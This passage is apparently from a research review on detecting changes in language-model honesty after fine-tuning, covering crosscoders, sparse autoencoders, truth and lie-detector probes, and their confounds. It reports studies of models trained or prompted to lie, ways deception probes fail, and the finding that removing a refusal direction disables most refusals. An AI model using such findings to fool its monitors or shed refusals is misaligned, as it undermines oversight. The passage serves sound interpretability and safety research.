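The score does not measure direction. A feature whose vector is (2, 0) in the base model and (0, 2) in the chat model scores 0.5 and counts as shared, even though the vector has rotated 90 degrees.

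### Shared features that look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the chat-only label is often wrong. The cause is the usual sparsity penalty for crosscoders, which is f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each feature.

This penalty can erase a weak vector. Suppose a feature's vectors should have lengths of 0.5 in the base model and 1 in the chat model, for a score of 0.75. If the penalty shortens each vector by 0.5, the lengths become 0 and 0.5, and the score rises to 1. The feature then looks chat-only, even though the base model has it too.

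The penalty can also split a shared feature in two. A shared feature with strength 1 and two vectors of length 1 adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature that are active together at strength 1, each with one vector of length 1, also add 2. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared version, so a concept that both models represent can appear in the results as one feature that fine-tuning removed and another that it added.

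Minder and colleagues replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that limits how many features can be active on average and leaves the vectors' lengths alone. The split version then uses up two places instead of one. They also devised a check called Latent Scaling, which finds the multiple β of a feature's chat contribution that best fits each model's activations:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it equally. The table shows how many features scored at least 0.9 in four comparisons, and what share of those were false because ν exceeded 0.6.

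| Models compared | Usual penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 (67.1% false) | 134 (0.7% false) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 (49.5% false) | 97 (13.4% false) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a version trained on medicine | 246 (95.5% false) | 0 |
| A 1.5B reasoning model and a version with more reinforcement learning | 59 (98.3% false) | 0 |

The last two kinds of training may still have added something, despite the zeros. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK features had ratios below 0.2 even though none reached the 0.9 cut-off. BatchTopK also favours shared features, because a feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total more than one that reduces it by 1 in a single model. Minder and colleagues tried a version without this bias. It labelled more features chat-only, but the number that Latent Scaling confirmed as specific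 to the chat model did not increase.

Even in Gemma, only 134 of the dictionary's 73,728 features were chat-only, while 62,373 were shared. But the base and chat vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.9 in only 61% of the shared features. In the other 39%, the two vectors were at least about 26 degrees apart. Much of what fine-tuning changed may therefore be in features that the length score classifies as shared.

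### Features for false information

Gemma's highest-scoring chat-only feature activates when the user gives incorrect information. The next two activate when a request leaves out something the model needs, and when the model has no access to the information requested. The fourteenth-ranked feature also responds to false information from the user. All four are relevant to sycophancy because they concern whether the model should simply answer as asked. They come from Google's full post-training, so the comparison can't show whether training for helpfulness produced them.

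Base models can already tell many true statements from false ones, so post-training probably did not create that distinction from scratch. The features might instead represent that the user has said something false, or that a correction should come next. Du and colleagues inferred from their patching experiments that post-training keeps old representations of facts and adds new ones, and these features could plausibly be among the new ones.

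The chat-only features could also be existing features that have become active in different contexts, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish these from features learned during chat training. Nearly half of the top feature's activations fall on chat template tokens, which a base model has had little reason to learn. Minder and colleagues' crosscoder with the usual penalty contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features with nearly the same direction, and about 60% of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts. In those cases, the two models seem to encode a concept the same way but use it on different occasions.

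The chat-specific features as a group affect what the model writes. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the contributions of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They ranked 3,176 BatchTopK features by score. Near the start of a reply, adding the top half closed 50% of the gap to the chat model's next-token predictions, while adding the bottom half closed only 6%. But over whole replies, the part of the chat activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it captured. A change that affects honesty later in an answer could therefore be in what the dictionary missed.

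Minder and colleagues steered with two refusal features, one of which made the model decline at first to explain how to make cheese. No comparable test isolates the false-information features. Researchers could remove those features while a user insists on a mistake and see whether the model stops correcting it. They could also add them when the user is right and see whether the model starts objecting.

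### Applying the old dictionary to the new model

Researchers can also train an SAE on the base model and use it unchanged on the chat model, as with a frozen probe. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* (Kissane et al., 2024) found that this worked surprisingly well for Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. It failed on a small share of activations with unusually large values, and on the first version of Gemma 2B.

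Galichin and colleagues repeated the test on six pairs of models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from ordinary web text to chats raised the share of variance that the base dictionaries left unexplained by about 5%, even in the base models. Switching from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%. Most of the increase therefore came from the change of text, and researchers who changed the text and the model at the same time could have attributed it to fine-tuning.

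Galichin and colleagues then looked at the 13–17% of tokens where the two models' activations differed most. On these tokens, the models shared only 10–50% of the features active in either. They call this feature drift and conclude that fine-tuning mostly recombines existing concepts. Fine-tuning may also have added new ones, because the dictionary's squared error was 30–70% as large as the squared difference between the two models' activations. Some of that error would exist without fine-tuning, but some could be new content.

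Their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B included a causal test. They selected the 64 features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and combined them to match the known refusal direction as closely as possible. The match was rough (cosine similarity 0.51), but removing the combined direction still cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%. A direction built from the 64 features that responded most in the base model had much less effect, and only five features appeared in both sets. This supports the idea that the chat model uses different features to recognise harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that refusal is made of old concepts, because this model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and enough vectors from a dictionary of 65,536 could approximate almost any direction, including a new one.

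### Why reconstruction error is ambiguous

Suppose an activation has three numbers and the base model uses only the first two, so its dictionary contains just (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The table shows how two possible changes affect the activation (2, 1, 0).

| Effect of fine-tuning | New activation | Old dictionary's reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds new content in the third number | (2, 1, 1) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 |
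| Moves the second number's content to the third | (2, 0, 1) | (2, 0, 0) | 1 |

Both changes produce the same error, but only the change in the top row adds new content. Training a new dictionary would remove the error in both cases, so a successful refit wouldn't distinguish them. It would help to fit a linear conversion that predicts the new activations from the old, the reverse of the conversions that repair decayed probes. This would succeed if content had only moved and fail if the new content was unrelated to anything in the old activations.

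*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) reports an experiment on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. After standard fine-tuning, the old dictionary's error was larger than if it had reconstructed every activation as zero. The paper concludes that fine-tuning had erased about 80% of the concepts, but moving them far enough could produce the same error.

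A small reconstruction error can also be misleading. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a study of models trained on their own output, notes that recovering good reconstruction does not guarantee anything about how individual features are organised. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), about 28% of the set of active features turned over during training, while unexplained variance rose only from 52.1% to 53.9%. The dictionary missed more than half of the variance from the start, so it could have missed new content without much effect on total unexplained variance.

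### When features change more than activations

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) used SFT to train copies of Gemma 3 1B on logical inference, mathematics, refusal or tool calling. The starting model was already an assistant, and none of the tasks concerned honesty. Activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in every layer tested. The similarity of the feature strengths fell much further, to 0.557 at layer 22 after training on logical inference. Chopra concludes that the activations looked stable even though their meaning had changed substantially.

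That is possible, because a few large numbers can dominate a cosine, as they did in Tsatsos's experiments. But feature strengths can also exaggerate a small change. If a feature becomes active only above a threshold of 1, a fall from 1.01 to 0.99 switches it off completely. Chopra didn't measure how far random changes of the same size would have reduced the similarity, so we can't tell from the figure of 0.557 how much of the difference was meaningful.

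Chopra also reports that refusal training disrupted 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, and suggests that safety training acts unusually early in the network. But the method lists ten features for each direction of change it flags as unusual, and it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so these totals don't measure how many features changed.

### What dictionaries add to an honesty direction

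Researchers have to decide in advance what to measure when they use a single honesty direction, or trait directions like those in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026). Minder and colleagues found a feature for missing information without setting out to, and a truth probe would probably not have revealed it. Researchers can look for changes even more directly by training a dictionary on the differences between two models' activations, as in *SAE on activation differences*, whose findings are preliminary.

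The main weakness of this method is that the feature labels may be inaccurate. Chopra had a language model sort automatically generated descriptions of features into categories. Four of the ten disrupted features listed at layer 22 after training on logical inference were classed as code, although the task involved no code. Training may have disturbed the representation of code, or the features may respond to something broader that code contains. A feature labelled "false information" could likewise respond to surprising claims, or to the kinds of statements that assistants usually correct.

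Causal tests can help show which of the changed features affect behaviour. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen assistant on mathematics and found that 100 features accounted for 25% of the total change in feature strengths. Accuracy in mathematics fell quickly when they set the most changed features to zero, while zeroing random features did little harm. Most features are inactive on any given token, though, so equally active features would be a fairer comparison than random ones. Putting worked examples in the original model's prompt also shifted 57 of the same 100 features, which suggests that training largely drew on features the model could already activate.

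Steering with some features doesn't change a model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) links a feature's effect to its connections with later parts of the network. A false-information feature could therefore accurately indicate that the user is wrong but have little influence on whether the model corrects them.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both become less committed to taking models apart in this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic, from decomposing models into interpretable components to safety work that could prove useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Tools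 that translate internal activity into text have been more tractable, and some of Anthropic's monitors are now built on them, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

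## Which unrelated changes can look like a change in honesty?

Fine-tuning changes a model's activations in many ways unrelated to honesty, and a probe meant to detect honesty can detect one of those changes instead. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) tested for this by fine-tuning two versions of each of five language models. One version learned to imitate correct answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the other learned to imitate plausible but incorrect answers. Both used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. The paper then tested whether probes could distinguish the "honest" version's activations from the "dishonest" version's.

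| Model | AUROC, original questions | AUROC, exam questions (MMLU) | AUROC, paraphrased questions | AUROC, two control versions (layer 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.58–0.59 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.55 | 0.994 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.52–0.53 | 0.999 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.55–0.57 | 0.992 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.000 | 0.913 | 0.54–0.56 | 1.000 |

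For the key comparison, shown in the last column, Zolfaghari trained two more versions of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the difference between honest and dishonest answers. Probes could tell these versions apart almost perfectly too. LoRA training evidently leaves detectable differences in the activations whatever the data, so a near-perfect AUROC between two fine-tuned models is not evidence that the probe has found honesty.

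### Why a fingerprint is easy to find

Suppose one of the thousands of numbers in an activation varies from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.01. If one training run happens to raise that number by 0.1 and another doesn't change it, the two models differ on it by ten standard deviations. A probe could identify the model almost every time, even if the shift had no effect on what the model wrote.

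The probes could also have relied on differences in the text. When Zolfaghari applied the same procedure to the models before fine-tuning, the best AUROC was already 0.72 to 0.84. A model gives the same activations for the same text, so the two classes must have contained different texts, presumably the correct and incorrect answers.

Zolfaghari argues that the fingerprint and the honesty signal are largely separate, because the cosine similarity between their directions averaged only 0.02 to 0.05. This is weak evidence, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. If the control runs shift activations by the vectors a and b, and the honest and dishonest runs shift them by h and d, the two directions are a − b and h − d. Their cosine similarity would be low even if all four shifts were random and unrelated to honesty. The honesty probe could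 therefore be detecting only the fingerprint of its own pair of runs.

A better control is to train several honest and several dishonest versions from different random seeds, fit the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Quirks specific to the runs used for fitting then can't raise the probe's accuracy on the others. Zolfaghari's three pairs of Gemma-2-2B models, each trained from a different seed, would allow a small version of this test.

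But fingerprints aren't entirely random, so some of them would survive it. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes 36 versions of one small model, each fine-tuned on medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text or narrative prose. A classifier given only their activations on a fixed set of texts identified the category of training data 61% of the time, against 20% by chance, even for datasets it hadn't been given before. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports a similar effect in 33 models trained for narrow purposes. The average difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on the first five tokens of unrelated web text, revealed what the model had been trained on. Adding that difference back during generation made the model write text resembling its training data.

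A placebo model's training data should be unrelated to helpfulness but otherwise match the helpfulness data as closely as possible in subject, format and length, or a probe could separate the two models by subject. In narrow fine-tuning experiments, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training data removed most of the trace that training left in the model, but sometimes also weakened what the training was meant to teach. Broad post-training may leave a fainter trace than these narrow experiments did.

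If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every activation, that vector cancels when researchers subtract a model's average activation for false statements from its average for true ones. A change that varies with the text does not cancel, and it can affect probes for any property. In Duan's tests, the AUROC of frozen probes for harmful requests fell by at least 0.05 in 36% of cases after routine model updates. Researchers who find that an honesty probe has weakened should check whether probes for unrelated properties, such as topic or grammar, have weakened as much.

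### Paraphrases and steering

The probes' AUROC dropped to between 0.52 and 0.59 when Zolfaghari reworded the questions, whether by swapping words, restructuring sentences or translating them into another language and back. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on surface wording. That is hard to reconcile with the results on MMLU, whose questions differ from the originals far more than a paraphrase does. A difference in the models may partly explain the discrepancy. The original computing environment had been lost, so the paraphrase test used LoRA weights that may have been trained with different settings. A probe that relied on features specific to one pair of models could fail on another pair whatever the wording.

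The steering test was inconclusive. Zolfaghari added the dishonesty direction to the honest models' activations, or subtracted it, at one or two times the average length of an activation. This is a very large change, and many of the outputs Zolfaghari inspected were just a few repeated words. In Llama, the rate of incorrect answers rose from 53% to 80% when the direction was added and to 78% when the same amount was subtracted. Adding and subtracting an honesty direction should not both raise the error rate, but general damage to the model could raise it in both cases. In the other models, most changes were small compared with the random variation expected from 60 answers.

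### How sampling noise imitates rotation

Even without a fingerprint, two estimates of the same direction rarely match, because each comes from a limited set of statements. The noise that inflates distances between activations also lowers the cosine similarity between the two estimates.

Suppose researchers estimate the truth direction twice in the same unchanged model, using different statements each time. Let D be the squared distance between the real averages for true and false statements. Let V be the total variance within each class, meaning the variances of all the numbers in the activation added together, and let n be the number of statements per class. Each class average has an error with an expected squared length of V/n, so the error in the difference between the averages has an expected squared length of 2V/n. The errors in the two estimates are independent. On average they add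 nothing to the dot product of the estimates, which stays at D, but they raise the squared length of each estimate to D + 2V/n. Dividing the dot product by the two lengths gives

expected cosine ≈ D / (D + 2V/n)

If D is 4 and V is 400, the expected cosine is 4 / (4 + 8) = 0.33 with 100 statements per class and 4 / (4 + 0.8) = 0.83 with 1,000. These correspond to angles of about 71 and 34 degrees, even though the true direction has not rotated. This can happen even when the classes are well separated. If the variance were spread equally over 400 dimensions, the class means would be two standard deviations apart and the best probe would have an AUROC of 0.92.

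*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) derives an equivalent formula that matched simulations to within 0.0015. The formula also predicted the agreement between estimates from real activations in a small Qwen assistant to within 0.001. Noise was a minor problem there. D was 0.7 to 2.4 times V when comparing harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the expected cosine between estimates from two halves of the data was about 0.98 to 0.99. In the example above, D is only a hundredth of V. Harmful requests differ from ordinary instructions in topic and style as well as in harmfulness, so a sycophantic and an honest answer to the same question would probably be much closer together. But D and V have to be measured for each dataset, and a cosine reported without them is hard to interpret.

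Checks on sample size can also overstate how stable a direction is. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that directions computed from 100 pairs of examples usually had a cosine above 0.9 with a reference computed from 500 pairs. The 100 pairs were drawn from the same 500, so the two estimates shared some errors. By the same reasoning as above, a cosine of 0.9 here implies an expected cosine of only about 0.76 between directions from two separate sets of 100 pairs.

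### Why reusing the statements has the opposite effect

Researchers usually give the base model and the fine-tuned model the same statements, which can make the two models' directions look too similar. If the sample's true statements are about unusually famous places, fame will distort both estimates similarly. These shared errors then contribute to the dot product of the estimates as well as to their lengths.

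The table continues the example with D = 4 and V = 400. In the columns for shared statements, fine-tuning changes nothing about the activations, except in the last column, where it changes only the truth direction.

| Statements per class | Direction unchanged, different statements | Direction unchanged, same statements | Direction rotated 90°, same statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
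| 1,000 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 |

When a direction is estimated from the same 100 statements per class before and after fine-tuning, the two estimates have a cosine of 0.67 even if the direction has turned by 90 degrees, because shared errors contribute 8 of the 12 units in each estimate's squared length. Estimating an unchanged direction from different statements gives a cosine of only 0.33. A researcher who compared either cosine with 1 could misjudge how much the direction had changed.

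Split-half reliability provides a fairer standard. Researchers divide the statements into two halves at random, estimate the direction from each half in the same model, and take the cosine between the two estimates. Call this R. If the real directions in two models have a cosine of c, and each model's direction comes from a different half of the statements, then

expected cosine ≈ c × √(R_base × R_tuned)

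The square root is the ceiling, the highest cosine to expect even if the direction has not moved. Dividing the measured cosine by the ceiling gives an estimate of c. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) compares the cosine between two directions in a language model with their split-half reliability instead of with 1.

Each half contains only half the statements, so R understates the reliability of a direction estimated from all of them. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the usual Spearman–Brown correction, which replaces R with 2R / (1 + R). In the example, R is 0.2 with 50 statements per class in each half. The correction raises it to 0.33, the reliability with all 100 statements per class.

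The reliability has to be measured in both models, because fine-tuning may make activations more variable without rotating any direction. Varshney did this when comparing a Qwen assistant with copies whose weights were stored at lower precision. At four bits per weight, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, while directions estimated from two halves of the data within the four-bit model had a cosine of 0.980 ± 0.005. Both models had read the same prompts, which should have raised the cosine between them, so the direction had probably rotated a little. At eight bits, the cosine with the original was 0.9999. Varshney recommends reporting such a result as "no detected movement", since the test could have missed a small rotation.

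Refitting a probe can make a model's representation of honesty appear to change even when the weights are identical. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different written instructions for a game in which it tells allies the truth and deceives rivals. Probes fitted separately for each of 14 instructions on the ally cases had AUROCs between 0.08 and 1.00 on the rival cases, which could easily look like a representation that kept inverting. One frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.00 on the same cases. For one instruction, the refit probe scored 0.08 and the frozen probe 0.986, although both were perfect on the ally cases. Researchers who refit probes should therefore also report results from a frozen one, and should refit on examples in which the truth and the expected answer sometimes differ.

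### Chat templates

An assistant normally receives messages in a chat template, while a base model receives plain text. A researcher who compares the two models in their usual formats therefore changes both the weights and the input.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) separated the effect of fine-tuning from that of the chat template by also testing the assistants without the template. Across eight pairs of models, disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" appeared in 12% of replies from the base models, 36% from the assistants on plain text and 53% from the assistants with a template. The template therefore accounted for 17 points of the 41-point difference between the base models and the templated assistants. In the middle layer, the assistants' average activation on plain text was only 38% of the way from the base model's average to the templated assistant's. The template alone doesn't explain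 the remaining distance, because the replies also differed between conditions.

Chat templates also affect truth probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had models answer factual questions either as a helpful assistant or in the role of someone with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe fitted on plain statements separated the true answers from the false ones with an AUROC of 0.63, while a probe fitted on the same statements inside a chat template reached 0.90. The second probe also read a different token, the marker that ends the assistant's turn, which may account for some of the improvement.

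Giving the base model the assistant's template doesn't solve the problem. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produced gibberish when given one because it had not learned the special tokens. Using plain text for both models makes the comparison cleaner, but it can hide real changes. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that the base and assistant versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar activations on web text, but that their activations in later layers differed on instructions. Maczan's three conditions are a reasonable compromise, as is writing the conversation in ordinary words with a few worked examples so that the base model can follow the format.

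### Response length

Helpfulness training often changes how long a model's replies are, and length can affect activations averaged over a reply's tokens. Suppose the first token of every reply has a value of 10 in some dimension and all later tokens have 0. The average is 1 for a 10-token reply and 0.1 for a 100-token reply. A probe using that average would measure length, and it would appear to detect honesty if honest replies tended to be longer.

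The simplest control is to match the lengths of the two classes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) sorts two sets of prompts, with median lengths of 248 and 113 characters, into 30 length bands and draws equal numbers from each band. When Zolfaghari also matched lengths, the honesty probes' AUROC fell by at most 0.003, so length does not explain those results.

When there are too few examples to discard any, researchers can pad the shorter prompts to reduce the difference in length. *Rift* (2026) proposes a signature of deception based on how many dimensions a model's activations occupy, which rises with the length of the text. The score was 0.160 for honest prompts and 0.238 for prompts to lie, which were longer. Adding neutral filler to the honest prompts raised their score to 0.179. Length therefore explained about a quarter of the gap, but the remaining gap still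 separated the honest and lying prompts in all 20 pairs. That gap could reflect deception or the role-play instructions that only the lying prompts contained.

Length is harder to control for when fine-tuning has changed it. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) studies a training stage that made answers about ten times shorter and also changed how often automatic detectors found a disclosure in them. Adjusting statistically for answer length reversed the apparent effect of training. The paper rejects that result because the training caused the change in length, so the adjustment removed part of the training's effect. Assigning target lengths instead reproduced most of the difference in detected disclosures. This shows that a change in length would be enough to produce most of the difference, but not that it was the actual cause.

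### Text that only one model would write

If each model generates its own replies, a probe can separate the models by their vocabulary, much as Nabi's prompts could be sorted by their words alone. If both models process the assistant's replies, the words are the same, but the text is likely under the assistant and may be unlikely under the base model. A difference in activations could then reflect this difference in likelihood.

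Von Klinski and colleagues show how much this can matter. In their original data, false answers followed a prompt to play a role and true answers followed an ordinary prompt. They then put both kinds of answer after the role-play prompt, where the model was unlikely to write the true answer. AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.33 for a probe that reads the model's reaction to the question "Did you lie?" Another existing probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, while two others barely changed. The true answers also didn't fit the model's assigned role, so their low probability may not be the only reason for the drops.

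A crossed design can separate the effect of which model wrote a reply from the effect of which model reads it. The base model and the assistant both write replies to the same prompts, and each then reads both sets. If their activations differ in the same way on both sets, which model wrote the replies is unlikely to explain the difference. A classifier that uses only the words gives a useful baseline.

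Training a lie detector on lies that the model under study wrote itself is sensible, but the detector may still fail to generalize. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*) trained the lie detectors from Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog on such lies because they suspected that using text the model hadn't written had caused earlier failures. How well the detectors transferred to new kinds of lie still depended more on surface similarity than on the researchers' categories.

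### A few very large numbers

Some values in a model's activations are far larger than the rest, and they can dominate a cosine as easily as they dominate CKA. Changing one of these values can therefore look like a larger change than replacing all the others. Suppose an activation has one value of 100 and 4,096 others with a typical size of 1. If fine-tuning replaced all 4,096 with unrelated values of similar size and kept the large one, the cosine between the old and new activations would be about 10,000 / 14,096, or 0.71. If it removed only the large value, the cosine would be 0.54.

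*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that massive activations mostly kept their size and position after instruction tuning in the Llama 2 and Mistral models it examined, but in Mixtral-8x7B they disappeared from the newline token.

A large value that is the same for true and false statements cancels out of a difference in means. One that varies from statement to statement adds noise, and one that appears only at certain tokens can make a difference in punctuation look like a difference in truth. Rescaling each dimension by its usual spread, as Tsatsos did, reduces the problem. The same scale, taken from one model, should be used for both, because separate scales would themselves create a difference between the models. Repeating the measurement without the few largest dimensions also helps.

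### Correctness mistaken for honesty

Zolfaghari's "dishonest" models learned to give wrong answers, but Zolfaghari does not claim that they still represented the right ones. A model that learned to represent the wrong answers as true would be mistaken rather than dishonest, and a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers could not distinguish the two cases.

To label a lie, researchers need to know what the model says when it has no reason to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues sampled five answers to each question under an ordinary assistant prompt and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. This ensures that the false answers contradict what the model otherwise says. But it also makes every honest answer correct and every dishonest one incorrect, so the probe could be detecting either honesty or correctness. The data lacks sincere mistakes, which an honesty probe should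 accept, and correct answers that contradict the model's own view, which it should flag. A model gives the second kind of answer when it agrees with a user who is right but would otherwise have answered wrongly.

A single changed answer doesn't establish that a model lied. Hopkins and colleagues found that a user's hint sometimes changed a model's answer at random, away from the user's view as well as towards it. When they had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of the labels changed. Repeating both the neutral question and the question with the hint would show how much of the switching is random.

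Statements can also be false without anyone being deceived. *Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on sarcasm, on a game in which the user asks for wrong answers only, and on deceptive lines that the model is only translating or reciting. The probes often wrongly classified these as deception. Adding such text to the honest examples would show whether a probe detects deception or only false-sounding language.

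Obedience also tends to accompany honesty in training data. Von Klinski and colleagues built a test in which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the incorrect answer followed it. Eight of the nine probes they took or adapted from earlier work had AUROCs below 0.4, so they mostly ranked the false answers as more truthful. A new probe, trained partly on examples where the model had been told to answer incorrectly, scored 1.00 on this test and 0.98 on the role-play answers, on which many of the other probes had done poorly.

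A probe can pass all the known controls and still be affected by a confound that nobody has thought of. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on separate tests for the likelihood of the text, the played character's beliefs and obedience to instructions. But its AUROC was only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same role-play prompt.

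## Which measures detect the changes that matter?

A useful measure would respond when fine-tuning makes a model less honest, but not when it changes something else. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) tests measures for sensitivity, which means responding to changes that alter what a network can do, and specificity, which means ignoring changes that don't. No measure did best in every test, and CKA missed changes that seriously damaged the network.

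### Sensitivity and specificity

To test specificity, Ding and colleagues compared pairs of BERT language models that differed only in their random starting weights. Such models behave much alike, so a good measure should rate them as similar. PWCCA, a version of CCA that gives more weight to important directions, failed this test. It rated layer 7 of one model as less similar to layer 7 of the other than to any other layer in its own model. CKA did better, rating the two seventh layers as more similar than layers 7 and 10 of the same model.

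The sensitivity test was to delete principal components from the last layer's activations, starting with the smallest, and measure how well a probe could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any deletion. A measure counted as detecting the damage once the distance it gave exceeded its usual distance between two models with different starting weights.

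| Measure | Components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the probe had lost more than half of its advantage over chance before CKA detected anything unusual, when only about 23 of the 768 components were left. In the earlier ten-dimension example, CKA missed the deleted honesty dimension in the same way.

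Ding and colleagues then quantified the test. For each set of models, they measured every representation's distance from the most accurate one and correlated these distances with the differences in accuracy. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

| What varied | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and layer | Film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
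| Starting weights and deleted components | Film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Random seed for fine-tuning | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Random seeds for pretraining and fine-tuning | Numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The bottom two rows are closest to the problem of honesty because they compare activations on ordinary inputs with accuracy on unusual ones. All three measures predicted accuracy on misleading sentence pairs fairly well, but were almost useless for numerical reasoning. Activations on neutral text may therefore sometimes predict how a model behaves when a user pressures it, but researchers can't assume this.

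The top two rows use a probe's accuracy as the standard, which tests whether the truth can be decoded from the model's representations. A model that still represented the truth but had started to lie would count as unchanged, so a test for honesty needs a behavioural standard.

### Later benchmarks

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to 24 measures and six tests, using networks for text, images and graphs. Two of the tests compare similarity scores with differences in the networks' predictions. Three check whether a measure can distinguish groups of networks trained on different data, and one checks whether it scores neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones. CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs.

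First place in language is only a weak reason to choose a measure. Among BERT models trained on film reviews, the correlation between CKA and differences in accuracy was −0.06, although it was 0.48 for differences in the predicted probabilities. CKA also did poorly on the test that may be most relevant to sycophancy, which involves shortcuts. Klabunde and colleagues added cues to the training data that gave away the right answer with varying reliability. A model that relies on such a cue resembles one that repeats the user's opinion instead of working out the answer. A score of 1 would mean that the measure always rated models trained with equally reliable cues as more alike than models trained with cues of different reliability. CKA scored 0.38, and the best measures, which compare each text's nearest neighbours, scored 0.64.

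Rescaling the activations before comparing them also affected the results. Two versions of Procrustes distance differ only in whether they first rescale the activations to a standard size. The version that rescales scored 0.49 at distinguishing BERT models by how many of their training labels were random, while the other scored 0.86. Rescaling can therefore discard evidence about how a model was trained.

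These tests cover only the last hidden layer of classifiers, so CKA's ranking may not carry over to a chat assistant's middle layers. Other benchmarks use standards even less suited to honesty. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) tests whether a measure groups together models with the same architecture and training method. A measure could pass that test by detecting only that a model was fine-tuned, even if it missed changes in how the model represents honesty.

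### Can similar activations produce different behaviour?

Two theoretical papers seem to disagree about whether networks with similar representations must have similar functions. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) uses simple linear networks to show that two networks can have similar representations but different functions, or the reverse. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) proves that similar representations guarantee similar function. But the proof counts two representations as similar only if both contain exactly the same information about the input, and it assumes that this information is extracted optimally. A fine-tuned model's later layers don't extract information optimally and may not use what a probe can find, so the proof doesn't rule out a model that represents the truth and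 says something else.

A large change in activations may have little visible effect on behaviour. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) followed the shape of activations in TinyLlama, Gemma and Mistral during fine-tuning. The activations reorganised substantially, but the refusal rate on harmful requests stayed at about 2–3%. The models' next-word probabilities also changed, so the refusal rate may have been too coarse to detect the effect.

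Researchers can make an overall measure more specific by comparing its results on two kinds of prompt. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) divides the change on harmful prompts by the change on harmless ones:

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

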